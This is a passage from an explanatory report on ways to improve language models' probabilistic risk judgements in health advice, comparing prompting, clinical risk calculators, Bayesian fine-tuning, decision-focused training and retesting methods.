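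One prompt variation asked the model for the historical frequency of similar events and told it to adjust from there. This improved the average Brier score by 0.011, while the models' average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.23. The gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in a simpler one. A second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and combined the instruction with others, also found no reliable gain.

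A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning made the Brier score worse by 0.030. The forecasts were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, up from 13, but they were no more accurate, possibly because the models had to invent the likelihood ratios. Working through the update helps when a word problem supplies the numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, found that a short step-by-step calculation brought the error close to its minimum. Asking for several estimates with a weight for each raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for unweighted estimates.

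These instructions mostly target base-rate neglect. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting agents, says that starting with the base rate keeps "a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating". Its next instruction, to weigh the most distinctive consideration first, is closer to what Ruth needs.

A developer could also supply the starting figure. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that showing a model an outside probability improved its Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098. But the correlation between its forecasts and that probability rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the benefit of combining the two fell by about half, so the model was contributing less information of its own. A chatbot given the cancer rate for 62-year-olds might stay close to that rate and make less use of what Ruth said.

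### Risk calculators as tools

A validated calculator can supply both the starting rate and the weight of each detail. The model chooses a calculator, finds the inputs in the conversation, runs the calculation and explains the result. Some calculators need the output of another, so the agent in *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) checks for this and runs them in the right order.

*AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to turn published research into 2,164 calculators. On 350 multiple-choice questions about patients' risks, GPT-4 was right 87.7% of the time with these calculators and 40.9% without them. However, every test question required a calculator, and not every question people ask a chatbot does.

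The results on real patient records were weaker. The researchers applied 16 common calculators to 698 emergency-department notes, and physicians reviewed the five patients each calculator ranked at highest risk. Where the calculator was at least partly suitable for the patient, the physicians judged 52% of the calculations correct and 29% partly correct. The system did badly on two calculators because it made wrong assumptions about missing values. In a separate test on hospital deaths, only 113 of 604 calculators ranked patients better than GPT-4 did alone, though many were designed to predict something else.

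Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, separated the calculation from the reading of the notes. On 440 cases, the small 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when it did both, and 97% when it extracted the inputs and a hand-written program did the calculation. When working alone, it received only the first part of each note, which probably accounts for 4 to 12 percentage points of the gap. The programs covered only 40% of the full set of 1,100 cases. The researchers also flagged 16 of the 55 formulas in the full set, including four that current guidelines have replaced. A calculator that used NICE's old CA125 cut-off would likewise be out of date, even if its arithmetic were correct.

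Models can write the missing programs, but the programs need checking. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) found that letting GPT-5.5 look up the rules and repair its programs raised the accuracy of the final answers from 73% to 87%.

Choosing the right calculator is harder when the request doesn't name it. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models vague clinical requests and access to a patient database, a search engine and a tool for running code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, selected 67% of the calculators needed, and 34% of its results were right. GPT-5 ran code only 0.06 times per task on average. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on worked examples that used the tools at every step raised its selection score from 20% to 57% and its share of correct results from 3% to 15%. The examples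 resembled the test tasks, so these gains are weak evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar ones.

Using tools more often doesn't always improve a model's answers. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that, on one set of maths problems, giving Llama 3.2 a calculator corrected 10 wrong answers but made 219 right answers wrong.

A calculator can also reproduce the original fault. If its formula omits weight loss, it will give Ruth and Ann the same risk. These studies mostly checked whether the results were right, so a tester would still need paired cases to learn whether access to a calculator changes the advice Ruth receives.

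### Training on examples of Bayesian updating

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to learn about individual users. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then saw which one they chose. The traveller had hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price.

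The researchers wrote a program that solves this problem with Bayes' rule. It starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, then updates their probabilities after each choice. They then trained the models to imitate the program's recommendations, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. The table shows how often each model picked the traveller's preferred option after five rounds. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time on flights.

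| Model | Flights, before | Flights, after | Hotels, before | Hotels, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 76% | 37% | 66% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 75% | 41% | 65% | 59% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 68% | 36% | 59% | 43% | 69% |

The program was right 81% of the time on flights. The training examples were all about flights, so the gains on hotels and shopping show that the skill transferred. When the same models were trained on the traveller's actual choices, they were right only 53% to 62% of the time on flights. The program's uncertain guesses were better training material than the right answers, perhaps because they show what a given amount of evidence justifies.

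Results with 500 real people were more relevant to this fault. The original models did well after seeing one choice but did not improve as they saw more. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheaper flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the original models as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption relies on a base rate and works well for typical travellers. The trained models improved with each choice but outperformed the originals only in some model families.

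*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what the training had changed inside Gemma. The model trained on the program's guesses made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the right answers. Probes of the first model's internal activity also recovered more accurate beliefs about the traveller. The model trained on the right answers held more information about the traveller than it used in its recommendations. Transferring the other model's beliefs into it closed part of the gap.

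These are small models from 2024, and choosing among three flights is quite different from judging a rare danger. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the method would help larger models or reasoning models.

### Training on risks or on decisions

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach on clinical notes describing artificial patients. They generated the patients from a statistical model, so they could calculate each patient's correct probability of a respiratory infection. Qwen3-8B, a small language model from 2025, estimated this probability and, in a separate session, decided whether to send the patient for further evaluation. The decision prompt stated the penalties for a missed case and a false alarm.

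The researchers measured regret, the extra expected loss from a decision compared with the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also calculated the regret that would result from acting on the model's stated probabilities. Four versions of the model received rewards for different things during training.

| What the training rewarded | Change in regret from acting on stated probabilities | Change in regret from actual decisions |
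| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate probabilities | −0.079 | −0.025 |
| Good decisions | −0.035 | −0.180 |
| Both, in separate examples | −0.069 | −0.153 |
| An accurate probability, then a decision that follows from it | −0.076 | −0.042 |

Rewarding accurate risk estimates improved the estimates but barely improved the decisions. A developer who trained a model this way and retested only its risk estimates would greatly overestimate the benefit to users. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions much more than the risk estimates, so the same test would miss most of the gain.

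The last method reduced regret from the decisions by 0.114 when the stated probability stayed in the conversation, and by much less when it did not. Users seldom ask for a probability first, so the smaller reduction is probably more relevant. The improvements held for trade-offs between the two costs that the training had not covered. The improvements from rewarding decisions also held when the researchers added deferring as a third option. Llama 3.1 8B gave broadly similar results. These results don't show that training on one illness would improve advice about another.

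For newer models, reasoning before answering may be enough to make their decisions match the probabilities they state. On artificial problems with three relevant features, GPT-5.5's regret was 0.029 without reasoning and 0.005 with it, and nearly all of the difference came from decisions that did not match its stated probabilities. Reasoning is less likely to help a model that has missed a relevant detail, and even with reasoning, the triage models did not benefit from the later turns of a conversation.

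### Asking for details and checking the draft

Training in Bayesian updating won't help if Ruth doesn't mention her weight loss, so the model has to choose which question is worth asking. In the earlier worked example, a yes about the detail raised the risk above NICE's 3% threshold. With a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 50, a yes would raise the risk only to 0.3%. Such an answer can't change the advice unless it combines with other evidence, however many people would say yes.

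A developer could train a model to ask for missing details by using scripted patients who reveal a detail only when asked about it. The reward would depend on the quality of the final advice, minus a small penalty for each question. The trained model should be compared with the same model before training, on illnesses not used in training, and the test should include patients who have nothing to reveal. The results for the KMed-31B prompt described earlier don't isolate the gain from asking. Calculators could also help if the model asked for missing inputs instead of assuming them.

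When the detail is already in the user's history, the system can retrieve the stored facts about the user before sending its draft, check whether any of them makes part of the draft unsafe, and revise it if so. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recommend such checks because the conversation history already contained the information needed to avoid most of the harms they documented, but they did not test any.

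A trial should run the check with the user's own profile, with no profile and, as suggested earlier for their judge, with a stranger's.

### Waiting for a better model

Upgrading the model is the simplest remedy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of ChatGPT health conversations rated high-risk rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries studied. The share then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have asked harder questions as the models improved, so the rise doesn't show that newer models gave worse answers to the same questions.

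*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) avoided that problem by giving every model the same forecasting questions. Four Claude models beat a forecaster who always gave the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033 in Brier score, but the newer versions and higher tiers were not significantly better than the others. Both studies tested models older than the best available in December 2026.

### Retesting after a change

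Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100 red-flag cases and 100 matched controls, then tries two changes. All the figures are invented.

| | Before | After change A | After change B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-flag cases sent to urgent care | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Controls sent to urgent care | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

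Both changes catch 20 more red-flag cases. Change A also doubles the false alarms and leaves the chatbot no better at telling red-flag cases from milder ones, so it only makes the chatbot more cautious. Change B improves the chatbot's judgement. When a developer announces that a new version refers more emergencies, readers also need to know how often it refers milder cases.

Even change B needs more evidence. If the two rounds of testing were independent, the gain of about 0.6 in d′ would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 1.1. Running both versions on the same cases usually narrows this interval.

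Those cases must be new to the developer as well as to the model. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues added two lines to a prompt after seeing results on their test cases, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 75% to 78%. They rightly labelled that gain exploratory, because a prompt chosen to suit particular cases will tend to look better on them than on others. A developer can avoid this problem by setting aside some cases, including every case of some illnesses, before starting work on the fix.

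The retest should keep the doorbell-style sentences and the changes of tone, because a remedy that makes a model more responsive to red flags may make it more responsive to everything. If the remedy is a new prompt, the developer should also test a prompt of similar length that doesn't mention risk. The main results should come from ordinary messages and free-text replies, because Sun and colleagues' experiment shows how much a gain can shrink when the format changes.
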